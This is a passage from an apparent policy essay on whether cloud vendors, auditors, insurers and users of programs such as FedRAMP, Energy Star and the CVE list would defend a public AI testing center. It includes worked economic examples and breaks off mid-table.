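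It is harder to say how much companies lobbied for the law. The trade association complaints that FedRAMP (2025) quotes date from 2023 and 2024, after the law had passed, and are mostly about delay. The law offered something to each group that might have lobbied. According to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2020), Connolly said the 2020 version would establish "an assumption of adequacy" for certified services, which would spare authorized vendors from proving themselves again at every agency and reduce duplicate work for agencies. The final act has a section on independent assessment, which gave the paid assessors a place in statute, and it created an advisory committee with seats for the private sector. These benefits don't prove that the groups asked for the law, since Connolly had a good public reason to want less duplication.

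The statute required the budget office to issue new guidance, and the resulting memorandum of July 2024 replaced the old policy completely, "effectively creating a new program with the same name", according to FedRAMP's page on the act. By then the program had also closed one of its two routes to authorization. Representative Nancy Mace complained that this left companies in limbo after they had invested time and money in it.

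The act also expires after five years, on 23 December 2027 (MeriTalk gives the end of September 2027), so FedRAMP's supporters in Congress have about a year to renew it. One of them, James Walkinshaw, who now holds Connolly's seat, wants Congress to consider as part of the renewal whether the office can recruit and keep technical staff. He has also warned against judging the program by how many certificates it issues.

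### What a certificate is worth to those who have one

Suppose ten authorized companies each earn $4 million a year selling one kind of software to agencies, and ten more would sell it if they could get authorized. If the government dropped the authorization requirement and all twenty split the same business equally, each would earn $2 million. An authorized company would pay up to $2 million a year to keep the requirement, and an excluded company would pay up to the same amount to end it. These amounts don't depend on whether the assessment makes anyone's data safer.

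Companies that already had authorization also wanted changes, because it came with continuing duties. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained in 2023 that FedRAMP often took 12 to 18 months to review a new product, and another 4 to 12 months to review a significant change to an existing one. The second delay hurt companies that were already authorized. FedRAMP conceded that its requirements had pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, which cost more and worked less well. An authorized company may reasonably want its authorization to stay valuable but take less work to keep.

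Newcomers were worse off because they needed a sponsor, and several agencies sponsored none of the services they used. FedRAMP estimated that even a company with a sponsor would need two to three years to finish. Agencies had to review documents for services that other agencies would later use with much less effort. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told vendors that they did not need an existing certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This helps newcomers compete, though it doesn't necessarily let the department use a service that nobody has assessed.

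### Faster reviews by a smaller office

FedRAMP authorized only about 350 services in its first 13 years. In late 2024 nearly 90 more were waiting for a final review, which took over a year and sometimes almost two. The FedRAMP office assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog and cleared it within months. By September 2025 a final review took less than 30 days, and the office had completed 131 authorizations under the traditional process in one fiscal year.

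In March 2025 the General Services Administration also announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It relies heavily on automated checks of a product's security instead of long written descriptions, and it does not require a sponsor, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates To Authorization Process*. The program will stop taking applications under the old process in June 2027 and plans to end the remaining old authorizations by the end of 2028, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*. The nearly 500 companies that had invested significantly in the old process have received a gradual transition and some lighter rules, but the old process will still end.

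The FedRAMP office shrank after 2024. Its director, Pete Waterman, said in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026) that it had more than 80 staff at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of whom worked on assessments. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about two dozen employees remained and that the office's annual budget was $10 million, the lowest in a decade.

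That is the same amount the US center gets. Companies compete for billions of dollars in federal cloud business that depends on FedRAMP, so by the usual measures FedRAMP has a far stronger constituency than the center. But these companies most needed a quick decision, which they got from a smaller office, and they had little reason to lobby for more people to examine their products.

Former staff told ProPublica that the program is now little more than a rubber stamp. Waterman replies that more people work on final assessments than ever before. His office has also made some unpopular demands that a rubber stamp would not make. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies, after some had protested that they lacked the resources to do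 it within days. But the General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", only to see that agencies have enough information to decide. The 2024 memorandum had expected FedRAMP to check companies' security claims, and many agencies lack the staff to check them themselves.

### When the customer wants the product to pass

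ProPublica's investigation of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services, shows why an agency with secrets to protect may not want a strict assessment. The Justice Department deployed GCC High in early 2020, before FedRAMP had reviewed it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have what they had asked for, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

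Microsoft's representative asked Justice officials to use their influence. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side and criticised FedRAMP's work. A new team of reviewers restarted the review in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized the product on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies were already using it, but attached a warning. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

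The Justice Department would have suffered if hackers had broken into GCC High. But that was only a possibility, while a failed review would have embarrassed the officials who chose the product and forced them to arrange an expensive replacement. A customer is much more likely to support a strict test before it has bought anything. This is an argument for letting agencies use an AI model only after an assessment, and for assessing models quickly, because agencies under pressure to adopt new tools will otherwise start using them without an assessment.

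### What agencies ask of AI companies

AI companies are also seeking FedRAMP certificates. In August 2025, the program set criteria for giving some AI services priority, and the next month it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list. It also limited its second 20x pilot to priority AI services, companies that had passed the first pilot, and a few critical tools (FedRAMP, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full certificate at the new equivalent of the old "moderate" level. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government hold pilot certificates. Nearly 100 products have started the process, including some from Anthropic.

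AI companies will submit to an assessment when federal sales depend on it. The chief executive of Procurement Sciences, whose software helps contractors bid for government work, said authorization would save customers months of checking the software's security, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*. But FedRAMP assesses how well a service protects the government's data, so a chatbot could pass and still have the dangerous abilities that the US center tests for.

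Federal purchasing rules have done much less to create demand for the center's tests. The budget office's 2025 AI memoranda leave most of the checking to agencies and vendors. The April memoranda require agencies to test high-impact uses of AI themselves. The December memorandum requires them to collect documents from language model vendors, such as the vendor's description of the model and its acceptable use policy. None of the memoranda makes a test by the center a condition of sale. When the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, it did not mention such a condition either.

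In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that agencies buying products for sensitive work should reject any that rely on unevaluated frontier models. This rule would fill part of the gap. A budget office memorandum could probably impose it without a new law, as the 2011 memorandum did for cloud services. The center would need enough staff to keep up, or agencies would soon ask for exceptions. A later administration could withdraw the memorandum, but by then some vendors would have passed the test and would want their rivals to have to pass it too.

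### Auditors as a constituency

FedRAMP's assessors depend on a government requirement for much of their work, and AI auditors could too. State legislators have proposed several ways to build a market for AI auditing. California's SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Illinois's SB 315 addresses demand by requiring large frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

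Auditors who got their customers from laws like these would have good reason to defend those laws, but no particular reason to defend the US center, which tests models for free and might look like a competitor. They could even oppose a bill that codified the center if it also overrode the state laws that provided their income. Their interests would change if a federal law had the center accredit them or write the tests they use, because they would then depend on the center for their work.

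One objection is that an assessor will defend paid work whether or not it finds any risks, and the case of GCC High supports this. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Both recommended the product anyway, according to ProPublica. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts privately because it knew they might be reluctant to include them in a report their client was paying for. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to it losing its accreditation.

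An assessor that sells worthless reports is less likely to lose customers than an ordinary business would be, since vendors buy the assessment mainly because the government requires it. The problem could be worse in frontier AI. FedRAMP's assessors can choose among hundreds of cloud companies, but an auditor of frontier models may have only five or six possible clients, and losing one would badly hurt its business.

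The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to developers. The memo exaggerates when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select, because the US center and the UK institute also test models. But its main idea is good, because an auditor has less reason to please a developer that can't choose its auditor. FedRAMP lacks this protection.

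The fee would be voluntary, however. A developer that expected a bad audit could decline to pay, unless a purchasing rule or a state law made the audit compulsory. Assigning auditors also would not reveal which of them did careless work. A public body would have to repeat some audits, perhaps one in ten, and compare the results to find that out. The US center could do this if it had the staff and the access. It would be a useful job for a small public body, but auditors would be unlikely to lobby for it.

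## Insurers as sponsors of safety testing

An insurer has to pay for the damage when a product it covers proves dangerous, while an auditor that passed the product usually keeps its fee. Some insurers have therefore funded safety tests or refused to cover companies that would not allow inspections. In the two best-known American cases, the testers were private bodies that no president or Congress could close. So far, insurers have shown little sign of needing the government's tests of AI.

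### Why an insurer might want a test

Suppose half of an insurer's clients are careful and cost it $20,000 a year each in claims, while the other half are careless and cost it $100,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $60,000. Careful clients may find this too expensive and leave, and the insurer then has to charge the careless ones $100,000. A reliable test that costs $5,000 would let it cover a careful client for $25,000, saving that client $35,000 a year.

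A test also helps with moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways for insurers to counter it, such as monitoring clients, requiring certain safety practices and refusing claims from clients who broke the terms. Any risk that an insurer removes after selling a policy is profit until the policy comes up for renewal. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.)

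Insurers do not always gain from safety. People buy less insurance when there are fewer accidents, and *The Dark Side of Insurance* warns that insurers may even work together to keep risks high. Competition is a more ordinary problem. If one insurer pays to make its clients safer, a rival can benefit by offering those clients a lower premium. An insurer may therefore prefer a private test to a public one whose results its rivals can read.

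### Underwriters Laboratories

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where many installations were new and some were dangerous. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a small laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with $350 of equipment, and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. Two insurers' associations, the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association, supported the laboratory financially. Because they paid jointly, no single insurer had to pay for tests that also benefited its competitors.

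The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. It published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, and it and its successors have since written more than 1,700 standards, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. In May 1914, Merrill described a new and enlarged plant to the National Fire Protection Association in a speech reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91*.

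Fire suited this arrangement well. Fires were common enough for insurers to know what they cost, the insurer of a burned building clearly had to pay, and an engineer could test a door's fire resistance by burning it. The insurers also did not need to persuade legislators, since they could pay Merrill themselves.

### The nuclear operators and their insurers

Private insurers were reluctant to cover nuclear power. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Congress had to create a scheme in the 1950s that required reactor operators to buy private insurance, capped at $50–65 million and backed by the federal government. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers came to hold a monopoly on insurance for harm to the public. Its nuclear engineers inspect plants regularly, and it adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find.

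After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission criticised the nuclear industry, and plant operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO inspects plants and shares the best practices it finds. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that the operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO. A company that left INPO would have trouble replacing this insurance, because the mutual insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best (quoted in *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, Captive International, 2024).

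The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all the operators. In one case that Trout takes from the book, a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Insurance was only part of INPO's power, since in this case INPO relied on a public regulator that the utility had reason to fear.

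The blogger Jack Devanney criticizes INPO, arguing that it belongs to the big utilities rather than the insurers, has no competitors to keep it efficient, and charges a plant about as much in dues as the plant pays for liability insurance. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but several reactor startups have balked at joining, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026)). The startups' reluctance suggests that membership is easier to sustain among companies that already run similar plants.

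### Have insurers defended a public tester?

Cases in which insurers fought to save a public testing body are hard to find. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists engagement with public regulators among seven ways liability insurers influence safety, but that engagement covers much more than defending regulators.

Car insurers are a fairly close precedent. They lobbied for a federal rule making airbags compulsory in new cars, and they benefited directly because airbags reduce insurers' claims at carmakers' expense. But they were supporting a rule rather than an institution, and when they wanted crash tests they developed their own, long before the federal road-safety agency did. Property insurers have also rated local building codes and pressed local governments to enforce stricter ones. This is probably the nearest precedent, because enforcing a code takes public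 inspectors. However, those inspectors check the buildings that the insurers cover, while the US center's tests are much less closely related to anything an insurer pays for.

Nuclear insurers may never have needed to defend the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the law makes the commission's inspections compulsory and insurers benefit from them whether or not they lobby.

### AI insurance in 2026

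In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest lets an insurer refuse claims under a general business liability policy for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt the exclusions, and that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

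Some AI cover remains despite these filings. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, points out that many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

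Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, though the amounts can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million insurance package that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, and the British insurer Testudo both have ties to the Lloyd's of London market. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest AI developers face potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in a high estimate, but even a much lower one would far exceed $50 million. Testudo's chief executive said that the developers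 would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

These specialists often decide whether to offer a policy by running simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes. The Journal calls this a de facto audit, and a developer can show the resulting policy to nervous investors. The article does not mention any insurer that relied on an evaluation by the US center or the UK institute. The US center's unpublished results would be little use to an insurer unless a client shared them.

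David Sacks, who is now on a White House AI task force, has suggested another role for insurers. He said an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability if their company's staff had reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. The threat might make executives fix the problem, but it might also make them prefer that staff not report problems in writing.

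### Two views of regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that good regulation requires information, and that insurers are often better than governments at collecting and using it. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money when it misjudges a risk. For example, they describe home insurers as regulating the risk that a house won't withstand a storm or an earthquake, which most buyers can't judge.

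Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. In their view, a company with insurance and an inspector may end up no safer than it would have been with neither. They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in safety when their rivals can benefit from it too.

The evidence Trout collects supports each side in different markets. American drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Even the sceptics accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can do well, and the nuclear insurers are specialised and largely free of competition.

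Both views are discouraging for a public testing body. If Ben-Shahar and Logue are right, a politician who wants to close the body can say that insurers will do its job. If Abraham and Schwarcz are right, most insurers have too little interest in safety testing to defend the body.

### Three conditions that AI meets unevenly

An insurer will fight for a public test only if the law is clear about who pays for an accident. When an AI agent makes a bad decision, the victim might sue the developer, the company that used the agent, or both. The kind of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer can also save money by keeping that standard low. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, gives the insurer a stronger reason to prevent accidents.

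Losses also have to be frequent enough for insurers to price. Losses from ordinary errors, such as an AI scribe adding a false note to a patient's record, are starting to become that frequent. AI-related lawsuits rose nearly tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The test also has to predict claims. The US center's tests for dangerous abilities are of little use for estimating how often an AI medical scribe invents a symptom. They are most relevant to catastrophes, where the law is unsettled and there is almost no record of losses. Cyber insurers are a partial exception because they pay for attacks that a more capable model could make more common. They might want early warning of such a model, even though the warning would not help them tell which clients are riskier.

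### Excluding a catastrophe costs less than preventing it

Insurers generally prefer not to cover catastrophic AI risk. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers also worry about facing many claims at once. An Aon executive has said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

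Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 businesses that use the same model, for up to $5 million each. Each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model fails so badly that every client claims the full amount. This would cost the insurer $10 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. The clients rarely think about such a disaster and will pay only $4,000 each for this part of their cover, a total of $8 million a year.

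A public testing body could halve the risk, but it will close unless somebody defends it. A lobbyist who costs $200,000 a year would give it a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Its survival would lower the insurer's expected claims by $5 million, so hiring the lobbyist would lower them by a tenth of that, or $500,000.

| Insurer's choice | Premiums | Expected claims | Lobbying | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
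| Keep the cover | $8 million | $10 million | None | −$2 million |
| Keep the cover and lobby | $8 million | $9.5 million | $200,000 | −$1.7 million |
| Exclude the risk | None | None | None | $0 |

Lobbying is worth the money if the insurer keeps covering the risk, but excluding the risk is better. An exclusion takes one clause, works immediately, and removes any chance of a $10 billion loss that could bankrupt the insurer. If clients were willing to pay $6,000 each, keeping the cover and lobbying would bring in an expected $2.3 million a year. Even then, each insurer would have a reason to let its competitors pay for the lobbying.

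### Making insurers keep the risk

A law could stop insurers from excluding these risks. Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. They could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the firms they insure, because a captive has little reason to challenge its owner. He expects insurers would not offer policies much above $500 million by default, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover together if the developers did not.

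Such an insurer would care a lot about testing. If each of five developers had a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion claim, expected claims would total $100 million a year. A test that reduced the risk by a quarter would save an expected $25 million a year, two and a half times the US center's budget.

A federal backstop, which some industry officials have requested, could give private insurers less reason to pay for tests that prevent the largest losses, because taxpayers would bear those losses. The Treasury would have more reason to want the tests, but it would be one government department defending another, and both answer to the president.

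Even an insurer with $10 billion at stake might not defend the US center. It would probably hire its own experts first, as American Nuclear Insurers did, and Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers. He acknowledges the concern that effective private regulation might keep the government from developing its own expertise. The insurer would most need a public tester for questions that require classified knowledge.

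## Energy Star and the CVE list: programs defended by their users

An insurer that lost access to a public tester could hire its own engineers. In 2025, users of two voluntary American programs, the Energy Star efficiency label and the CVE list of software flaws, faced losing programs they could not replace as easily. Both programs survived. Companies have had less success defending a law that protects them when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress keeps renewing that law for a few months at a time.

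### Who relies on Energy Star

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992. The EPA decides how efficient a product must be to carry the program's logo, and the Department of Energy develops the tests, according to The Independent's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump. What about other efficiency efforts?* Manufacturers take part voluntarily. The logo is useful to them because almost 90% of Americans recognize it, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). Many utilities offer rebates on appliances that carry the logo, so they don't have to test the appliances themselves.

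Building owners rely on another part of the program, software called Portfolio Manager, which records a building's energy use and compares it with that of similar buildings. According to the Building Owners and Managers Association (BOMA, 2026), it covers over 330,000 buildings, which contain nearly a quarter of the country's commercial floor space. Owners use the data to cut costs and comply with local regulations. If the EPA switched the software off, those regulations would still apply, and each owner would have to find another tool that the city would accept.

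### The campaign to keep it

In April 2025, more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments signed a letter asking the administration to keep Energy Star. In May the EPA nevertheless told staff that it planned to eliminate the program, and the president's budget request included no money for it. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin doubted the agency's estimate that the program had saved Americans over $500 billion. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation argued that a private company would rate appliances if people found the information useful. That might happen eventually, but a new logo would take years to become as familiar, and cities would have to adapt their reporting rules.

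The program's users then focused on Congress, which must agree before an administration can legally end the program, according to Engadget's *Trump admin announces plans to shut down the Energy Star program*. They sent more than 900 letters, according to Commercial Property Executive's *Energy Star to Gain $33M Lifeline From Congress for 2026*. The appropriations committees of both chambers supported the program, but BD+C's *Strong bipartisan support in Congress for saving the Energy Star program* warned that a full-year stopgap bill would probably leave out detailed instructions, and the EPA might then spend the money on something else.

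A regular spending act that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 requires the administration to spend at least $33 million on Energy Star, according to Facilities Dive. The same act gave the US center "up to" $10 million. The administration could therefore legally spend less than $10 million on the center, but it would break the law by spending less than $33 million on Energy Star.

The users' contribution to this outcome is hard to measure. The act passed the House 397–28 and the Senate 82–15, according to Connecticut Public (2026), but it funded several departments, so these votes don't measure support for Energy Star. The National Association of Manufacturers credited its own advocacy in *ENERGY STAR Program Gets EPA Funding for FY2026*, but trade associations usually do. Still, a Republican Congress protected a program that President Trump wanted to end, and the industries asking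 for that protection included real estate and construction, where he has longstanding ties.

Energy Star's users were also lucky that their opponents had little money at stake. KIOS reported that the calls to end or privatize the program came mostly from conservative and libertarian groups. An AI testing body that could delay a valuable product would have richer opponents.

### A new department in charge

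The $33 million was about 3% more than Energy Star got in 2024, but less than the $36 million in the Senate's first bill. A coalition letter published by ASHRAE (2026), a society of heating and cooling engineers, described the $33 million as significantly below the funding of a decade ago. The EPA had also lost staff, which slowed certification of new products.

In March 2026 the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the department would lead Energy Star for the next ten years. Existing law lets them divide the work by agreement, so they did not need a new one. Their agreement covers trademarks, computer systems and databases, but BOMA noticed that it does not mention staff. It also leaves unclear whether the EPA's money will move to the department, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. Utility Dive's *Congress presses DOE’s Wright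 on Energy Star, permitting reform* (2026) reported that the department then asked Congress for no extra money to run the program in 2027. The House Appropriations Committee proposed about $33 million, still through the EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

The Department of Energy, the program's new leader, is not an obvious supporter of efficiency rules. In June it proposed permanently ending compulsory standards for home appliances (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). But it has successfully run a similar partnership with building owners, which gave supporters some hope when the agencies finalized their transition plan (Freedman, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, 2026). BOMA welcomed the ten-year agreement because it lets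 members keep putting time and data into the software.

Building owners would notice within days if Portfolio Manager stopped working. Nobody would notice as quickly if the department let the label's efficiency requirements become lax, and some manufacturers, like some FedRAMP vendors, might prefer a certificate that is easier to get. Users would therefore reliably defend the software and the logo, but probably not strict requirements.

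### Two days in April 2025

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw an identifier, so a software company's warning, a hospital's security scanner and a government alert can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the list with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The program began in 1999 and came within hours of losing its contract in April 2025.

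- **Tuesday 15 April, during the day.** MITRE warned that its federal funding would run out on Wednesday. One of its vice presidents, Yosry Barsoum, predicted harm to vulnerability databases, security products, emergency response and critical infrastructure. MITRE said that the website would stay up but that it would add no new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The security industry reacted with alarm.
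- **Late Tuesday night.** CISA extended the contract, as reported in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).
- **Wednesday morning.** CISA announced the extension, according to HSToday's *CISA Extends CVE Program Contract With MITRE for 11 Months, Avoiding Disruption*. It had used an option in the existing $57.8 million contract, which would now run until 16 March 2026, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* explained.
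- **Also on Wednesday.** Members of the program's board launched the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit intended to keep the program stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025).

The outcry may not have saved the contract. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later wrote on the agency's website that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue" (Hartman). If so, CISA might have extended the contract that night anyway. But Barsoum had thanked the industry for its support and said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which is hard to reconcile with Hartman's account. CISA also had reason to play down how close the contract came to lapsing.

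Companies that had built CVE identifiers into their products already knew what they would lose, and they objected the same day. The effect of their objections is less clear. Building owners and manufacturers had months to organise in defence of Energy Star, but supporters of a body that depends on a contract may get only an afternoon's notice.

### Who should own the list

The CVE Foundation was one possible candidate to run the CVE program. A commentator claimed in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* that the foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over, but it has not had to prove this. CISA wanted to remain in charge, as Andersen explained on its behalf in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*.

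In 2026 Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would put the CVE program under CISA by law. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE board, described its terms in a post for the security company runZero. The program's funding would stay available until spent, instead of expiring at the end of the year. The board would have at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint those with rotating seats, but could remove members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. The US center's director had no similar protection from removal in April.

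Beardsley liked much of this, though he expected that he might lose his own seat as a result. He worried that other countries would build separate lists if the US government formally owned this one. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA officials were concerned that rigid rules would make the program harder to adapt. On 30 June the House rejected the terms for debating the defense bill, before members could vote on the amendment. The Senate's version does not mention CVE.

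CISA and MITRE ended the immediate danger without a new law by renegotiating the contract to remove its expiry date. Sources told Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, that the program now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. But the CVE board, which advises the program, has not seen the new contract's terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, so it can't judge how secure the program is.

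In autumn 2026, the main worry about the CVE list was the quality of its entries. The number of reported flaws was rising fast, partly because AI tools were finding so many. CISA published an improvement plan in September, but outside experts were skeptical because the plan did not address how to identify the affected software and CISA had not released the figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

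NIST used to add context to CVE entries, but now does so for only some. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about cyber threats, blames a shortage of staff and money, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Security companies can supply some of this context themselves, so they have less reason to fight for NIST's version than for the numbering system, which has no good substitute because its value comes from everyone using the same one.

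### One chairman against 35 associations

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. (The agency CISA, created in 2018, has the same initials.) The law expired on 30 September 2025 and was not in force during that autumn's government shutdown. It lapsed again early in 2026 and now runs until 11 December.

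On 1 November 2026, 35 associations representing banks, airlines, power companies, hospitals, water utilities and other businesses asked Congress to renew it for ten years, according to MeriTalk. Few members of Congress seem to disagree. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee had unanimously approved a long renewal, and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the equivalent Senate committee, had two bipartisan bills to do the same. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chaired that committee, refused to let a long renewal through.

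Paul wants to add a ban on government efforts to pressure social media companies into restricting speech. He objects to CISA's work on online content during the Biden administration. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, and The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* also notes that the two are not directly linked. Paul's free speech concern may be reasonable, but the 35 associations can't resolve it because they don't control what CISA or the FBI says to social media companies.

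A Senate chairman has several ways to stop a bill. He decides what his committee considers, and Paul canceled a meeting at which Peters expected a vote on renewal. The Senate can skip the committee and pass a bill quickly only if no senator, including Paul, objects. Otherwise, the majority leader has to use days of floor time and find 60 votes, which he will rarely do to overrule a chairman from his own party.

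Supporters therefore need to attach the renewal to a bill that Congress can't easily abandon. In 2025 the House left the renewal off the list of amendments for the annual defense bill (Friedman, 2025, *House approves rule for debate on fiscal 2026 NDAA*). In July 2026 the House included it, but passed the bill by only 216 to 212. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill that month over its cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. The renewal now depends on negotiations over a bill that is controversial for unrelated reasons.

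The short extensions also reduce the pressure for a long one. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how companies share information, though the uncertainty might discourage new ones from starting. Industry associations quoted by Federal News Network warned that a long lapse would be much worse and would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Each extension spares companies that harm and lets Paul keep waiting for his amendment.

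He will lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, has cosponsored a ten-year renewal. The companies may therefore get their law because of the election, even though renewal was hardly an issue in it.

### When users would feel the loss

Users have a strong reason to defend a program once they have built its output into their own products, contracts and routines, and they feel the loss soonest if they need a steady supply of new output. Suppose an output is worth *V* dollars a year to a company, and that it loses a share *d* of its remaining usefulness each year once nobody maintains it. In year *t* after the closure, the company's loss is

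*V* × (1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ).

The table uses invented values of *d* for three kinds of output, each worth $100,000 a year.

| Output | Usefulness lost each year | Loss in year one | Loss in year three | Loss in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for new flaws | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
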